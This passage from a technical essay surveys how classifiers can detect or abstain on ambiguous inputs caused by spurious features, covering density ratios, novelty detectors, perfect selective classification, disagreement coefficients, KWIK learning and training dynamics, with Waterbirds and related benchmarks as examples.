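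A *density ratio* divides p(x) by the density of some background distribution. The ratio doesn't depend on the units, but someone has to choose the background distribution. For the four clouds, a good choice would be the same birds and scenes paired at random. Waterbirds on land would then be 17.2% of the pictures, compared with 1.2% in the training set, and landbirds on water would be 19.9%, compared with 3.8%. The other two groups are more common in the training set than they would be under random pairing, so flagging every ratio below one picks out exactly the two minority groups, in any number of dimensions. This works because we already knew that bird and scene were the features to separate.

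Whether an input counts as typical-looking therefore depends on both the detector's representation and its threshold. The same mallard can count as typical-looking when the detector uses pixels but not when it uses a well-chosen ratio. Moving the threshold from 1% to 5% can also change the mallard's classification.

### New objects on familiar backgrounds

Researchers studying spurious features and novelty detection have mostly tested whether detectors flag inputs that belong to no known class. In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) trained networks on versions of Waterbirds and tested them on pictures of land and water without birds. These landscapes belong to neither class, so the detector should flag them. A waterbird on land does belong to a known class, and Ming and colleagues explicitly treat shifts within known classes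 as a different task.

Each threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar pictures. With a score based on the classifier's outputs, the detector also accepted 59.9% of empty landscapes when bird and background were unrelated in training, and 74.4% when 90% of the training birds had the matching background. The results varied by about 12 percentage points between runs, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The networks were using the scenery, since they classified 93.9% of the empty water scenes as waterbirds.

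With a 70% match between bird and background, the Mahalanobis distance accepted only 0.8% of images with neither birds nor familiar scenery, such as house numbers, but it accepted 69.4% of the empty landscapes.

Later results on the same kind of test are much better. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used features from a standard network without training it further on Waterbirds. With these features, a simple detector based on the distance to the nearest training images accepted only 4.8% of the landscapes, and their own method accepted 4.7%. Further training on Waterbirds generally made detection worse, so the choice of features evidently mattered a great deal.

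Novelty detectors also did poorly on a set of celebrity portraits in which the classes were hair colours and the new cases were bald men. Zohrabi and colleagues' method accepted 93.7% of the bald men, and all 11 methods they compared it with accepted more.

Their method would be a poor way to catch the mallard, because it is designed to accept minority groups. It first averages the features of each class into a *prototype* and classifies the training images by their nearest prototype. Misclassified images, often those with unusual backgrounds, get a prototype of their own. After one round of reassigning images and recomputing averages, the method scores a new input by its distance to the nearest prototype. A waterbird on land should then be close to a prototype made from other waterbirds on land. Accepting it is correct by the benchmark's standard, which counts flagging a known class as a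 false alarm.

A detector can instead use the classifier's confidence, flagging inputs whose most probable class gets a low probability. Li and colleagues object that uncertainty about the label is different from novelty. ImageNet photographs that show several objects make a classifier uncertain, even though they come from the same source as the training data. Confidence scores barely distinguished such photographs from new kinds of image, with a success rate of about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

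This supposed fault could be useful for disputed inputs. Zohrabi and colleagues illustrate it with artificial data, in which a classifier biased by a spurious feature has low confidence on a minority example of a known class. A confidence filter might therefore hold back a mallard that a density filter passes. But if the network relies wholly on the background, it will be confident and wrong, and the confidence filter will pass the mallard too.

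### Flag rates within known classes

There is little evidence on how often novelty detectors flag minority groups, and most of it is indirect. For comparison, *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) tests whether a score separates a classifier's errors from its correct answers, rather than new inputs from old ones. It measures the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct answer.

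For one type of network, plain confidence detected errors better than the Mahalanobis distance on each of six ordinary test sets, including wildlife photographs and tissue samples. Confidence scored between 86.5% and 98.1%, while the distance scored between 67.7% and 90.4%. Even the lowest score is well above the 50% expected by chance, so the errors did tend to look somewhat unusual.

The distance did better than confidence on several tests with entirely new classes. On digits held out of training, for example, it scored 97.3% and confidence 93.8%. It did worst on new varieties of known classes. Jaeger and colleagues trained a classifier on broad categories with one kind of object left out of each, then tested it on the missing kinds. The distance scored 57.6% and confidence 81.8%. This test is closer to the mallard's situation than a test with new classes, though the missing kinds are new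 objects, not new pairings of familiar features.

Other studies measured flag rates by class or group, and their results are mixed. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) found that using a single threshold for all inputs spreads false alarms unevenly across classes. In several cases, the detector accepted as few as 70% of the inputs from some known class. Setting a separate threshold for each class kept false alarms close to the intended 5%. *Fair Outlier Detection* (2020) warns that detectors may flag members of minority groups significantly more often than other people.

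Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024), in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, tested that worry on simulated data. They began with two groups of 1,000 and removed up to 80% of one. Two of their detectors, an isolation forest and an autoencoder, flagged the reduced group more often. An isolation forest measures how few random cuts separate a point from the rest. An autoencoder is a network that compresses inputs and scores them by how badly it reconstructs them.

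A third detector, the local outlier factor, flagged the shrunken group less often than the other group. It compares the density around each point with the density around its neighbours, so it measures points in a sparse group against that group's own density. Ding and colleagues' data had only 15 dimensions, and even their smallest group was about a sixth of the total, so the results may not apply to a group of 56 photographs among 4,795.

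Minority images in Waterbirds can be easy to find by means other than density. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) measures how easily a slight perturbation changes a trained model's classification of each training image. The method flagged 69.6% of the waterbirds on land and 70.7% of the landbirds on water, compared with 3.5% and 7.3% of the two majority groups. In total it flagged 462 images, or 9.6% of the training set, and 169 of these were from the minority groups.

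In the 1,000-dimensional example above, an exact density detector with the same budget would catch only about 13% of the waterbirds on land. This comparison is loose, because the 13% comes from idealised clouds and the other figure comes from real photographs. Still, the method that found most of the exceptions used the trained model's behaviour, which a density fitted to the inputs leaves out.

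## Answering only when all fitting hypotheses agree

A system can also check for disputed inputs directly, without estimating how unusual an input is. It keeps the version space V₀, the set of rules in the hypothesis class H that fit the training data. If all these rules give the same answer to a new input, the system gives that answer. Otherwise it abstains.

This system makes no errors if every training label is right and H contains a rule h* that is right on every possible input. Since the labels are right, h* matches all of them and so belongs to V₀. The system answers an input x only when every rule in V₀ gives the same answer, so its answer must be h*(x), which is right.

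The proof doesn't use a novelty score or assume that new inputs resemble old ones. If only the bird rule and the background rule are left, the system abstains on the mallard in the bamboo forest and answers "waterbird" for the gull over a stormy sea. But a system that abstains on everything also makes no errors, so this one's usefulness depends on how many inputs it can answer.

In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) studied how many inputs a classifier must leave unanswered to guarantee zero errors, a setting they later called *perfect selective classification*. They proved that answering only when all fitting hypotheses agree covers at least as many inputs as any other strategy with this guarantee. Suppose another system answers "landbird" for the mallard while both rules fit the data. If the bird rule were the true one, the training data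 could have been the same, so the system would have given the same answer and been wrong. The argument applies to any filter that lets through an input on which fitting hypotheses disagree, whether the filter is a novelty detector or a threshold on the classifier's confidence.

### The cost on data like the training data

If new inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, the system's abstention rate equals the probability of the region of disagreement, P(DIS(V₀)). El-Yaniv and Wiener found a limit on this rate for a class with finitely many rules. With probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of n training inputs,

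abstention rate ≤ (|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

where |H| is the number of rules. An ordinary learner picks any fitting rule and always answers. A similar formula limits its error rate, but with ln |H| in place of |H| ln 2. The table compares the two limits at 95% confidence for a training set the size of Waterbirds.

| Rules in H | Ordinary learner's error rate | Abstaining learner's abstention rate |
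|---|---|---|
| 100 | at most 0.16% | at most 1.5% |
| 1,000 | at most 0.21% | at most 14.5% |
| 10,000 | at most 0.25% | no useful limit |

The difference arises because an ordinary learner does badly only if some single bad rule fits the training data, and there are at most |H| such rules. The abstaining learner does badly if every rule in some set fits the training data and the set's members disagree on many inputs, and there are up to 2^|H| such sets. El-Yaniv and Wiener showed that no general limit can be much better than theirs, using a class in which each rule answers "yes" to one input of its own and "no" to all others. In such a class, a training example labelled "no" rules out at most one rule.

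With infinitely many rules, the system may have to abstain on everything. In El-Yaniv and Wiener's example, the inputs lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other, and the true rule is a straight line between them. For any new point on the right-hand arc, some line touches the arc only there. Shifting that line slightly to the right puts the new point on its left but keeps every labelled point on the correct side. The shifted line therefore fits the data, yet it disagrees with the true line about the new point. The same is true of the left-hand arc, so fitting lines disagree on every new point, however large the training set.

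Most data don't lie on such arcs. For straight-line rules and inputs from a mixture of Gaussian clouds, El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that the abstention rate falls towards zero as the training set grows. However, their upper bound on the rate involves the logarithm of the sample size, raised to the power of the number of dimensions. With 4,795 images and only ten dimensions, that term is about two billion, so the bound is not useful at this scale.

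The system can compare the rules without listing them. It can add the new picture to the training set with the label "waterbird" and search for a rule that fits everything, then repeat the search with the label "landbird". If both searches succeed, the picture is disputed. El-Yaniv and Wiener use this test for straight-line rules, where each search is a standard calculation. For a large neural network, the test is useless unless the searches are limited to plausible rules, because otherwise both would succeed for almost any new picture.

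### The disagreement coefficient

Counting rules is a crude way to predict the abstention rate, because many rules in a class may be nearly identical. A better measure is the *disagreement coefficient*, which the learning theorist Steve Hanneke introduced in 2007. Hanneke (2011), in *Rates of convergence in active learning*, defines it in two steps. Start with the rules that differ from h* on at most a share q of inputs:

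B(h*, q) = {h in H : P(h(X) ≠ h*(X)) ≤ q}

Then compare the share of inputs on which these rules disagree among themselves with q, and take the largest ratio over all values of q:

θ = sup over q > 0 of P(DIS(B(h*, q))) / q

If θ is 2 and every surviving rule differs from h* on at most 1% of inputs, then at most 2% of inputs are disputed. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv explain that n correctly labelled examples leave only rules that differ from h* on at most a fraction of about 1/n of inputs, ignoring logarithmic factors and a factor for the flexibility of the class. The abstention rate is then at most about θ/n.

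The coefficient is moderate for some useful classes. For linear rules through the centre of a sphere in D dimensions, with inputs spread evenly over its surface, Hanneke gives a value between π√D/4 and π√D, or between 25 and 99 when D is 1,000. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) derives an upper limit on the coefficient for decision trees, which classify an input through a series of simple tests.

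### A threshold and an interval

Two small examples show how much the coefficient can vary. Suppose again that a bird's height in a picture is equally likely to be anything up to 100 pixels. The right label is "near" for birds at or above some cut-off height and "far" for the rest, and H contains one hypothesis for each possible cut-off.

After n labelled pictures, the cut-offs that fit lie between the tallest bird labelled "far" and the shortest labelled "near". These cut-offs disagree only on birds in that gap. The nearest labelled bird on each side of the true cut-off is on average about 1/(n + 1) of the range away, so the gap averages about 2/(n + 1). With 99 pictures, about 2% of birds remain disputed on average. The disagreement coefficient is 2, because cut-offs within q of the true one disagree only on heights within q of it, an interval of width 2q. A density-based detector would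 not single out the disputed birds.

Now let the right label be "yes" for heights between two unknown values a and b, and "no" otherwise. H contains every such interval, including those that consist of a single height. Suppose the true interval is so narrow that all n labels are "no". An interval then fits if it contains no labelled height. For any unlabelled height, the interval containing just that height fits and labels it "yes", while many other fitting intervals label it "no". So every height is disputed except the n in the training set. *Activized Learning* (Hanneke, 2011) uses this example to show where disagreement-based methods fail.

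But any two fitting intervals give almost the same answers. Each lies within a gap between labelled heights, so the region where they disagree is no larger than the two longest gaps combined.

| Labelled pictures | Cut-offs: share disputed | Intervals: share disputed | Most that two fitting intervals can differ (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 2% | 100% | 9.4% |
| 999 | 0.2% | 100% | 1.4% |
| 9,999 | 0.02% | 100% | 0.19% |

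Any two rules can therefore disagree rarely even when the region of disagreement covers every input. For example, if 1,000 rules each differ from h* on a different 0.1% of inputs, no two of them differ on more than 0.2%, but on every input one rule differs from the rest. Researchers who train two networks and count their disagreements measure the pairwise rate, while the abstention rate depends on the size of the whole region.

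After a single "yes", all fitting intervals must contain that height, and they disagree only near the two ends of the true interval, on about 4/(n + 1) of all heights. But the first "yes" can take a long time to appear if the interval is narrow. Hanneke's coefficient for an interval that covers a share w of inputs is 1/w or 4, whichever is larger. If w is 1.2%, the share of waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds dataset, the coefficient is 83, and the first "yes" takes 83 random pictures on average.

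Hanneke observes that this problem typically arises when the true rule is simpler than the class allows. If H permits two separate intervals and the true rule is a single interval, a tiny second interval could still lie anywhere among the unlabelled inputs. The same problem arises when a person wants a rule with no exceptions but the learner's class also includes rules with exceptions.

The *star number* of H is the largest number of inputs for which, starting from some rule in H, we can change the answer to any one of them without changing the others, by switching to another rule in H. It is 2 for cut-offs and infinite for intervals. Hanneke (2015), in *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms*, proves that the abstention rate is at most a constant times the star number divided by n, plus a small term for confidence, whatever distribution the inputs come from. A network that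 can fit any labelling of 4,796 images has a star number of at least 4,796, so this bound gives no guarantee for such a network trained on the 4,795 Waterbirds images.

In *Activized Learning*, Hanneke also found a way around the interval problem for learners that only need to be accurate. The learner picks a disputed height and considers only the fitting intervals that contain it. These all lie in the same gap between labelled heights, so they all give "no" outside that gap, and the learner adopts that answer there. This saves many labels. But if the true rule gives "yes" for only one height, the learner will get that height wrong. A random bird has no chance of being exactly that height, so the error doesn't affect average accuracy, but it matters a great deal if somebody else can choose the input.

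### Inputs that an opponent chooses

When a system abstains, a person can supply the missing label, which removes rules from V₀. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994) used this idea in an algorithm that requests a label only if two fitting rules disagree. In *Theory of Disagreement-Based Active Learning*, Hanneke (2014) illustrates the idea with plus and minus signs on a page, separated by an unknown line. If every line that separates the labelled signs puts a new point on the minus side, the learner can deduce that the point is a minus without asking. In *Active Learning via Perfect Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2012) showed that a method that rarely abstains can be turned into one that requests few labels.

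Those results measure abstentions on random inputs, but Taylor and colleagues point out that a system's behaviour can change the inputs it receives. In their example, the Soviets learn that a tank classifier is in use and disguise their tanks to look American. The abstention rate on old photographs would then be a poor guide to the rate on new ones.

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, dropped the assumption of random inputs. Their framework, KWIK for short, treats learning as a series of rounds:

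- The environment picks an input, if it likes the most troublesome one available.
- The learner either answers or outputs "I don't know".
- If an answer is wrong by more than a set margin, the whole run counts as a failure.
- After "I don't know", the learner observes the label. After an answer, it observes nothing.

A KWIK learner must keep the probability of failure below a chosen δ. It must also keep the total number of "I don't know" outputs below a fixed limit, however long the run lasts. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) describes KWIK as the first formal framework for learning with abstentions when inputs arrive one at a time.

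The simplest KWIK method for a finite class is the *enumeration algorithm*, which applies the unanimity rule in every round and deletes the hypotheses that each new label contradicts. Suppose H contains four hypotheses that fit the photographs in the tank story (Soviet tanks in sunshine, American tanks under cloud): judge by the tank, judge by the light, answer "Soviet" only if both indicate it, and answer "Soviet" if either does. The table shows how the algorithm handles four new photographs.

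| New photograph | Tank | Light | Both | Either | Learner's output | Rules left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet tank, sun | Soviet | Soviet | Soviet | Soviet | "Soviet" | All four |
| Soviet tank, cloud | Soviet | American | American | Soviet | "I don't know" | Tank, either |
| American tank, sun | American | – | – | Soviet | "I don't know" | Tank |
| Another Soviet tank, cloud | Soviet | – | – | – | "Soviet" | Tank |

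The learner abstains twice before it identifies the rule. In general, it can abstain at most |H| − 1 times. Whenever it abstains, at least two remaining rules disagree, so the label eliminates at least one of them. The labels never eliminate h*, so at least one rule always remains. The bound doesn't depend on the order of the inputs or on who chooses them.

Li, Littman and Walsh give the example of a bar where one regular starts a fight whenever he is present, unless one particular peacemaker is there too. The learner has to predict whether a fight will break out in a given group, without knowing who the two are. With 20 regulars there are 1,048,576 possible groups, but only 380 ways to choose a troublemaker and a peacemaker. The learner can therefore abstain at most 379 times, even though it will never see most of the groups.

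The number of abstentions is also bounded for some infinite classes. Suppose three numbers describe each step an agent takes, and the penalty for the step is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. The agent has learned that the penalty is 3 for [1, 1, 1] and 1 for [1, 0, 0]. It has never seen [0, 1, 1], but subtraction shows that the penalty must be 2. It can't determine the penalty for [0, 0, 1], because no linear combination of the known steps produces it. With d numbers per step and exact penalties, the agent abstains at most d times. Comparing the inputs alone, as a novelty detector might, would give no basis for treating the two new steps so differently.

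Combining KWIK learners can help avoid refining a boundary within the wrong concept. One learner can look for the right brightness threshold while another looks for a rule based on the tanks. The combined system abstains if either learner does, or if their answers differ. Li, Littman and Walsh give a numerical example in which one learner assumes that the output is the distance from an unknown point and the other assumes a straight line. If an input of 2 gives 2 and an input of 8 gives 4, only one rule of each kind fits, but for an input of 1 the two rules predict 3 and 5/3 respectively. Neither learner would abstain alone, so only comparing their answers shows that the output is unsettled. With k learners, such conflicts add at most k − 1 abstentions to the total for the separate learners, because each conflict eliminates at least one learner.

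### Abstaining more to avoid a single error

The limit of |H| − 1 is small only if the class is small. Suppose an alarm should sound for exactly one combination of n yes-or-no features. Until the learner sees that combination, it could be any of the unseen ones. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) notes that a KWIK learner may need 2ⁿ − 1 examples to identify the combination. For 20 features, that is 1,048,575 examples. A learner that guesses "no alarm" for every unseen combination makes one error in total.

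Whether a million questions are worth asking depends on how much harm that error would do. They wouldn't be worth asking to avoid misfiling a bird photograph, but they may be in the safety-critical systems that Taylor and colleagues have in mind, where a single error could be catastrophic.

Allowing one error can greatly reduce the number of abstentions. Take 100 rules with yes-or-no answers, and suppose somebody reports any error the learner makes. The learner follows the majority if at most nine rules dissent, and otherwise abstains. Each abstention removes at least ten rules, so the learner can abstain at most nine times before it makes an error. If the majority is wrong, at most nine rules remain, and the learner can finish with no further errors and at most eight more abstentions. It therefore abstains at most 17 times in total, compared with up to 99 times for a learner that may never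 err. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) describes learning with a limited number of errors as lying between KWIK and ordinary online learning.

KWIK also assumes that abstention is temporary. That suits the tanks, where a few labels resolve the ambiguity, but not a picture of two different birds, which will always be ambiguous. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021) instead treats abstention as a legitimate long-term choice. It compares the learner with a competitor that may abstain regularly but makes few errors.

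### When the right rule is missing

The guarantee of no errors depends on *realizability*, the assumption that H contains the true rule. If H contains only rules about light, they all classify an American tank in bright sunshine as Soviet, so the system gives that wrong answer instead of abstaining.

If the labels contradict every rule in H, the enumeration algorithm eliminates them all, which shows that the true rule was never in H. But a KWIK learner observes labels only when it abstains, and it doesn't abstain on inputs where all the rules make the same mistake. Such a mistake goes unnoticed unless somebody checks the learner's answers.

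A wrong label can do the same damage. Suppose only the tank rule and the light rule remain, and a user mistakenly labels a sunlit American tank as Soviet. The learner deletes the tank rule, then judges by the light and never abstains again. Waterbirds contains wrong labels of this kind, so the simple algorithm could delete the bird rule there too.

When errors are random, a learner can collect repeated labels before it rules out any hypothesis, but this takes many more abstentions. To estimate the bias of one coin to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, Li, Littman and Walsh's method needs 738 abstentions. Without noise, a single observation of the probability would be enough. For the weighted sums above, noise raises the limit on abstentions from d to about d³/ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors, where ε is the permitted error.

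Gelbhart and El-Yaniv deal with random inputs when no rule in H is perfect. Their method keeps every rule whose training error is within a calculated margin of the lowest, and answers only if all of these rules agree. With high probability, each answer then matches that of the best rule in H. This guarantee is weaker than correctness, because if the best rule relies on the background, the method reproduces its errors.

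The margins are also wide. A class has a *VC dimension* of 10 if it can label some set of ten inputs in every possible way but no set of eleven. If the best rule in such a class makes no training errors, Gelbhart and El-Yaniv's formula gives a margin of 32 percentage points at 95% confidence for the 4,795 Waterbirds images. The background rule has an error of 5%, well within this margin, so it isn't excluded. Excluding it would take about 36,000 images, or about 1.8 million with the older method they improve on. A class that contains modern image networks would need far more.

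Without random inputs, the problem is even harder. Szita and Szepesvári extended KWIK in 2011 to cases where the true rule is not in the class. According to *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, they assume that some rule in H is close to the truth and that the learner knows a limit on the distance. Taylor and colleagues report that even for linear rules, the number of labels may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

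Computation is another obstacle, because the enumeration algorithm has to keep track of every rule. This is easy for 380 pairs of bar regulars but infeasible for all the possible settings of a neural network. In 2016, Taylor and colleagues knew of efficient KWIK algorithms only for simple classes, such as small finite sets and linear rules in few dimensions. They listed extending these algorithms to neural networks as an open problem.

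### Giving the rules different weights

A Bayesian learner can handle infinitely many rules. It starts with a prior that gives the rules weights adding up to 1. The learner discards every rule that a correct label contradicts, so the true rule's share of the remaining weight never falls.

A cautious learner could consult only the rules that currently hold at least a share α of the remaining weight, and answer if they agree. If the true rule started with a weight of at least α, the learner always consults it and so never makes an error, even if an opponent picks the inputs. Whenever the learner abstains, the label contradicts at least one of the consulted rules and so removes at least a share α of the remaining weight. After T abstentions, at most (1 − α)ᵀ of the original weight is left. The true rule still accounts for at least α of it, so

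T ≤ ln(1/α) / ln(1/(1 − α))

For an α of 1%, the learner can abstain at most 458 times, however many rules there are. But α must be no larger than the true rule's starting weight, which nobody knows. If each extra bit in a rule's description halves its weight, a true rule that takes 20 bits to describe gives a limit of about 14.5 million abstentions. A program that recognises waterbirds would be much longer than 20 bits, so the limit would be much higher.

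Taylor and colleagues argue that a Bayesian tank classifier could become uncertain about exactly the right photographs if it had a variable for how much the light matters to the label. They consider it quite difficult in practice to choose the right variables and track the probabilities efficiently.

The prior itself may also be wrong. In the 2016 talk that MIRI published, Taylor replaces the assumption that it is right with a weaker one, which she calls a *grain of truth*. Let Q be the learner's prior over rules and P the unknown correct one. For some number k, every rule f must satisfy

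Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k

This limits the damage from a bad prior. For any fixed series of inputs, the rules under which the learner would make a serious error have a total probability under P that is at most k times their total under Q. If the learner calculates a one-in-a-million chance of such an error and k is 1,000, the correct chance is at most one in 1,000. Taylor said that early results for learning from labelled examples suggested that a system could perform fairly well under this assumption while avoiding catastrophic behaviour, though the work was unfinished. The assumption still requires Q to give some weight to every rule that might be true. If Q gives the bird rule no weight, no value of k will satisfy the inequality.

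## How often such inputs occur in data and in trained networks

A system that abstains on every disputed input is practical only if such inputs are fairly rare. Their frequency depends partly on which combinations of features the training data include, and partly on which of the rules that fit the data count as plausible. Trained networks give some evidence about which rules are plausible.

### Groups that a training set misses

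Suppose one picture in 100,000 shows a pelican in a bamboo forest. If a kind of picture occurs with frequency p, a random sample of n pictures includes none of that kind with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so a training set of 100,000 pictures has a 37% chance of including no such pelican. If a system trained on that set later processes 100 million pictures, about 1,000 of them will show one.

An engineer who finds no examples of a group in n random inputs can still put an upper limit of 3/n on its frequency p, with 95% confidence. If p were above 3/n, the chance of missing the group would be below e⁻³, or about 5%. For 100,000 pictures, the limit is three in 100,000, which allows up to 3,000 of these pelicans among the next 100 million pictures. Lowering the limit to one in 100 million would take 300 million training pictures.

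This limit is valid only for random samples. The reduced Waterbirds set of 4,555 images contains no waterbirds on land, so the formula would put their share at 0.07% or less. Their share of the full training set is 1.2%. The formula's estimate is too low because the experimenters removed those images on purpose.

Groups that are each rare can together account for many pictures. If 10,000 groups each make up one in 100,000 pictures, together they make up 10% of all pictures. A training set of 100,000 pictures will miss about 3,680 of these groups, and the missing groups will account for about 3.7% of later pictures.

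The *Good–Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives this total without a list of the missing groups:

estimated share of inputs from unseen groups = (number of groups seen exactly once) / n

In the example, about 3,680 groups appear exactly once, and dividing by 100,000 again gives 3.7%. This share estimates how often a new picture belongs to a group that the sample lacks, because removing a picture from the sample leaves its group missing only if it was the only picture of that group.

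The estimate depends on how engineers define the groups. If they group pictures by species alone, a pelican in a bamboo forest belongs with all the other pelicans. If they treat every distinct arrangement of pixels as a group, almost every picture is alone in its group, and the estimate is close to 100%. Hypotheses that fit the data can also agree on an unseen group, such as the gull over a stormy sea. In the Waterbirds dataset, they disagree on waterbirds on land despite 56 training examples of that group.

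### Rare groups in benchmark datasets

LaBonte and colleagues list the group sizes for three other datasets that researchers often use alongside Waterbirds. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether the celebrity in a portrait is blond, and the spurious feature is gender. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether the second of two sentences contradicts the first, follows from it (an *entailment*) or does neither. The spurious feature is negation in the second sentence, since it is most common in contradictions. In CivilComments, the task is to classify online comments as toxic or not, and the spurious feature is the mention of an identity, such as a religion or gender.

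| Dataset | Rare group | Training examples | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond men | 1,387 | 0.9% |
| MultiNLI | Entailments with a negation | 1,521 | 0.7% |
| MultiNLI | Neither, with a negation | 1,992 | 1.0% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments that mention an identity | 17,784 | 6.6% |

In CelebA, a rule that uses only the spurious feature, gender, and calls all women blond and all men not blond is wrong for 45% of the portraits, because most of the women aren't blond. A rule that judges by the hair but never calls a man blond is wrong for only 0.9%, so it fits the data if the error tolerance is 1%. In MultiNLI, a rule that answers "contradiction" whenever there is a negation, and otherwise judges by the meaning, is wrong for 1.7% of the pairs.

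CivilComments is less extreme. Only 16% of the comments that mention an identity are toxic, so calling them all toxic would misclassify 34% of the training set. A rule that calls none of them toxic but is otherwise correct would misclassify 6.6%.

As with Waterbirds, these percentages are weak evidence about data in general, because researchers built or chose the benchmarks to show the effect. CelebA labels 40 attributes, which make 780 pairs, and hair colour and gender are one pair with a strong imbalance. To estimate a general rate, somebody would have to survey datasets and features without selecting them for this problem. The benchmarks also leave out groups with no examples, since nobody can measure accuracy on them.

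### Disagreement between early and late training

LaBonte and colleagues also tested whether trained networks disagree on the rare groups. Their 2023 experiments used two older networks, ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text. They compared each fully trained network with a version saved after 10%, 20% or 50% of its training, and ranked a pool of new examples by how much the two versions' predicted probabilities differed. They then obtained labels for the 20, 100 or 500 examples with the largest differences and used them to adjust the network's last layer.

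In the table, "worst group" means the group or groups on which standard training did worst. For Waterbirds and MultiNLI, the shares combine two groups. The "no adjustment" networks were trained on the original training set and the pool together, with the classes balanced.

| Dataset | Worst group's share of the pool | Its share of the most disputed examples | Accuracy on worst group, no adjustment | Adjusted on random examples | Adjusted on disputed examples |
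|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 50% | 67% | 81.9% | 91.1% | 93.0% |
| CelebA | 1% | 2% | 67.2% | 80.2% | 83.9% |
| CivilComments | 7% | 24% | 61.4% | 80.5% | 79.1% |
| MultiNLI | 2% | 4% | 69.2% | 65.0% | 70.7% |

In all four datasets, the worst group was over-represented among the most disputed inputs. In CelebA that group was blond men, who appeared in about 91 of the 9,934 portraits in the pool. They still made up only about 2% of the most disputed portraits, or about ten in a list of 500.

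The researchers also compared each network with a copy in which they had randomly switched off part of the last layer. The blond men's share then rose to 13%, though the worst groups' share in MultiNLI was only 3%. So how often networks appear to disagree on a rare group depends a good deal on which networks one compares.

The accuracy figures are weaker evidence for disagreement than they first appear, because adjusting the last layer on random examples worked almost as well for Waterbirds and slightly better for CivilComments. For CelebA, random examples did 3.7 percentage points worse, but this may be chance, since their results had a standard deviation of 6.4 points over three runs. Much of the gain probably came from the adjustment step itself, which gave the classes equal weight. Still, the disputed examples brought accuracy to within about three points of a method that requires a group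 label for every example.

LaBonte and colleagues proved that disagreement should favour minority examples under simplified conditions. Suppose a network's output is

α × (core feature) + β × (spurious feature) + (irrelevant features)

The two versions of the network compute identical features and have the same α + β, so they differ only in how they divide this total between α and β. For example, the early version might have α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, and the late version α = 0.4 and β = 0.6. If both features equal 1 for a waterbird on water, and the irrelevant features are ignored, both versions output 1. For a waterbird on land, the spurious feature changes to −1, so the early version outputs 0.2 (waterbird) and the late version outputs −0.2 (landbird).

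In general, the gap between the outputs is the difference in β multiplied by the difference between the two features. The features differ more when they have opposite signs, as they do for minority examples. This holds whichever version relies more on the spurious feature, which is useful for CivilComments, where accuracy on the worst group fell during training.

The theorem compares a minority example with a majority example that has the same label and equally strong features, but real majority examples vary in feature strength. A faint bird on a vivid lake might have a core feature of 0.1 and a spurious feature of 2, which produces almost as large a gap as the waterbird on land. When the majority outnumbers the minority by 100 to 1, a few such pictures can fill most of the list. If both versions rely on the background equally, the gap is zero on every example, including those both get wrong.

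### Why networks use a spurious feature they don't need

Networks usually use a spurious feature even when the core feature predicts every label and they could fit the training data perfectly without the spurious one. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) investigated why in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, using tasks in which a linear rule based on the core feature is always right and the spurious feature adds no information. They found that both the geometry of the data and the slowness of training can lead a classifier to use the spurious feature.

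The geometric explanation concerns the *max-margin classifier*, the linear rule with the smallest weights that gives every training example a score of at least 1 for its correct class. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that the weights had to grow as they added examples of handwritten digits or small photographs. They suspect that larger samples include harder cases.

When the minority group is small, the classifier needs only small weights on the core feature. It can classify the majority mainly by the spurious feature and put just enough weight on the core feature to classify the minority correctly. This takes smaller weights overall than relying on the core feature alone.

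Let ρ be the size of the core weights needed for the minority alone, divided by the size needed for all the examples. If the spurious feature is always 1 or −1, its weight w satisfies

1 − 2√ρ ≤ w ≤ 1/ρ − 1

As the minority gets smaller, ρ falls and the classifier relies more on the spurious feature. When ρ is 0.9, w is at most 0.11. When ρ is 0.01, w is at least 0.8, so reversing the background lowers the score of a majority example by at least 1.6, which is enough to misclassify an example that scored 1.

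Slow training can have the same effect even if the max-margin classifier would ignore the background. Networks learn by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that most reduces the error. At the start, all examples have about equal influence. If the background matches the bird in a fraction p of the examples, the first step changes the background's weight in proportion to 2p − 1. In Waterbirds, 2p − 1 is 0.9, compared with 1 for an equally strong core feature that always matches.

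Later steps could undo this, but they shrink as the errors shrink. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the background's influence relative to the core feature falls only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. At that rate, halving the influence left after 1,000 steps would take a million steps.

They tested this explanation by making two versions of every image in a dataset, one with a matching spurious feature and one with the opposite. They then duplicated the matching versions until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates don't change the geometry, since any boundary that separated the images before duplication still separates them afterward. Yet networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the spurious feature.

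The proofs cover only linear models, and Nagarajan and colleagues expect other causes in harder tasks. But both causes would bias every training run in the same way, which helps explain how several networks could agree on the wrong answer for the mallard in the bamboo forest.

### Disagreement between training runs

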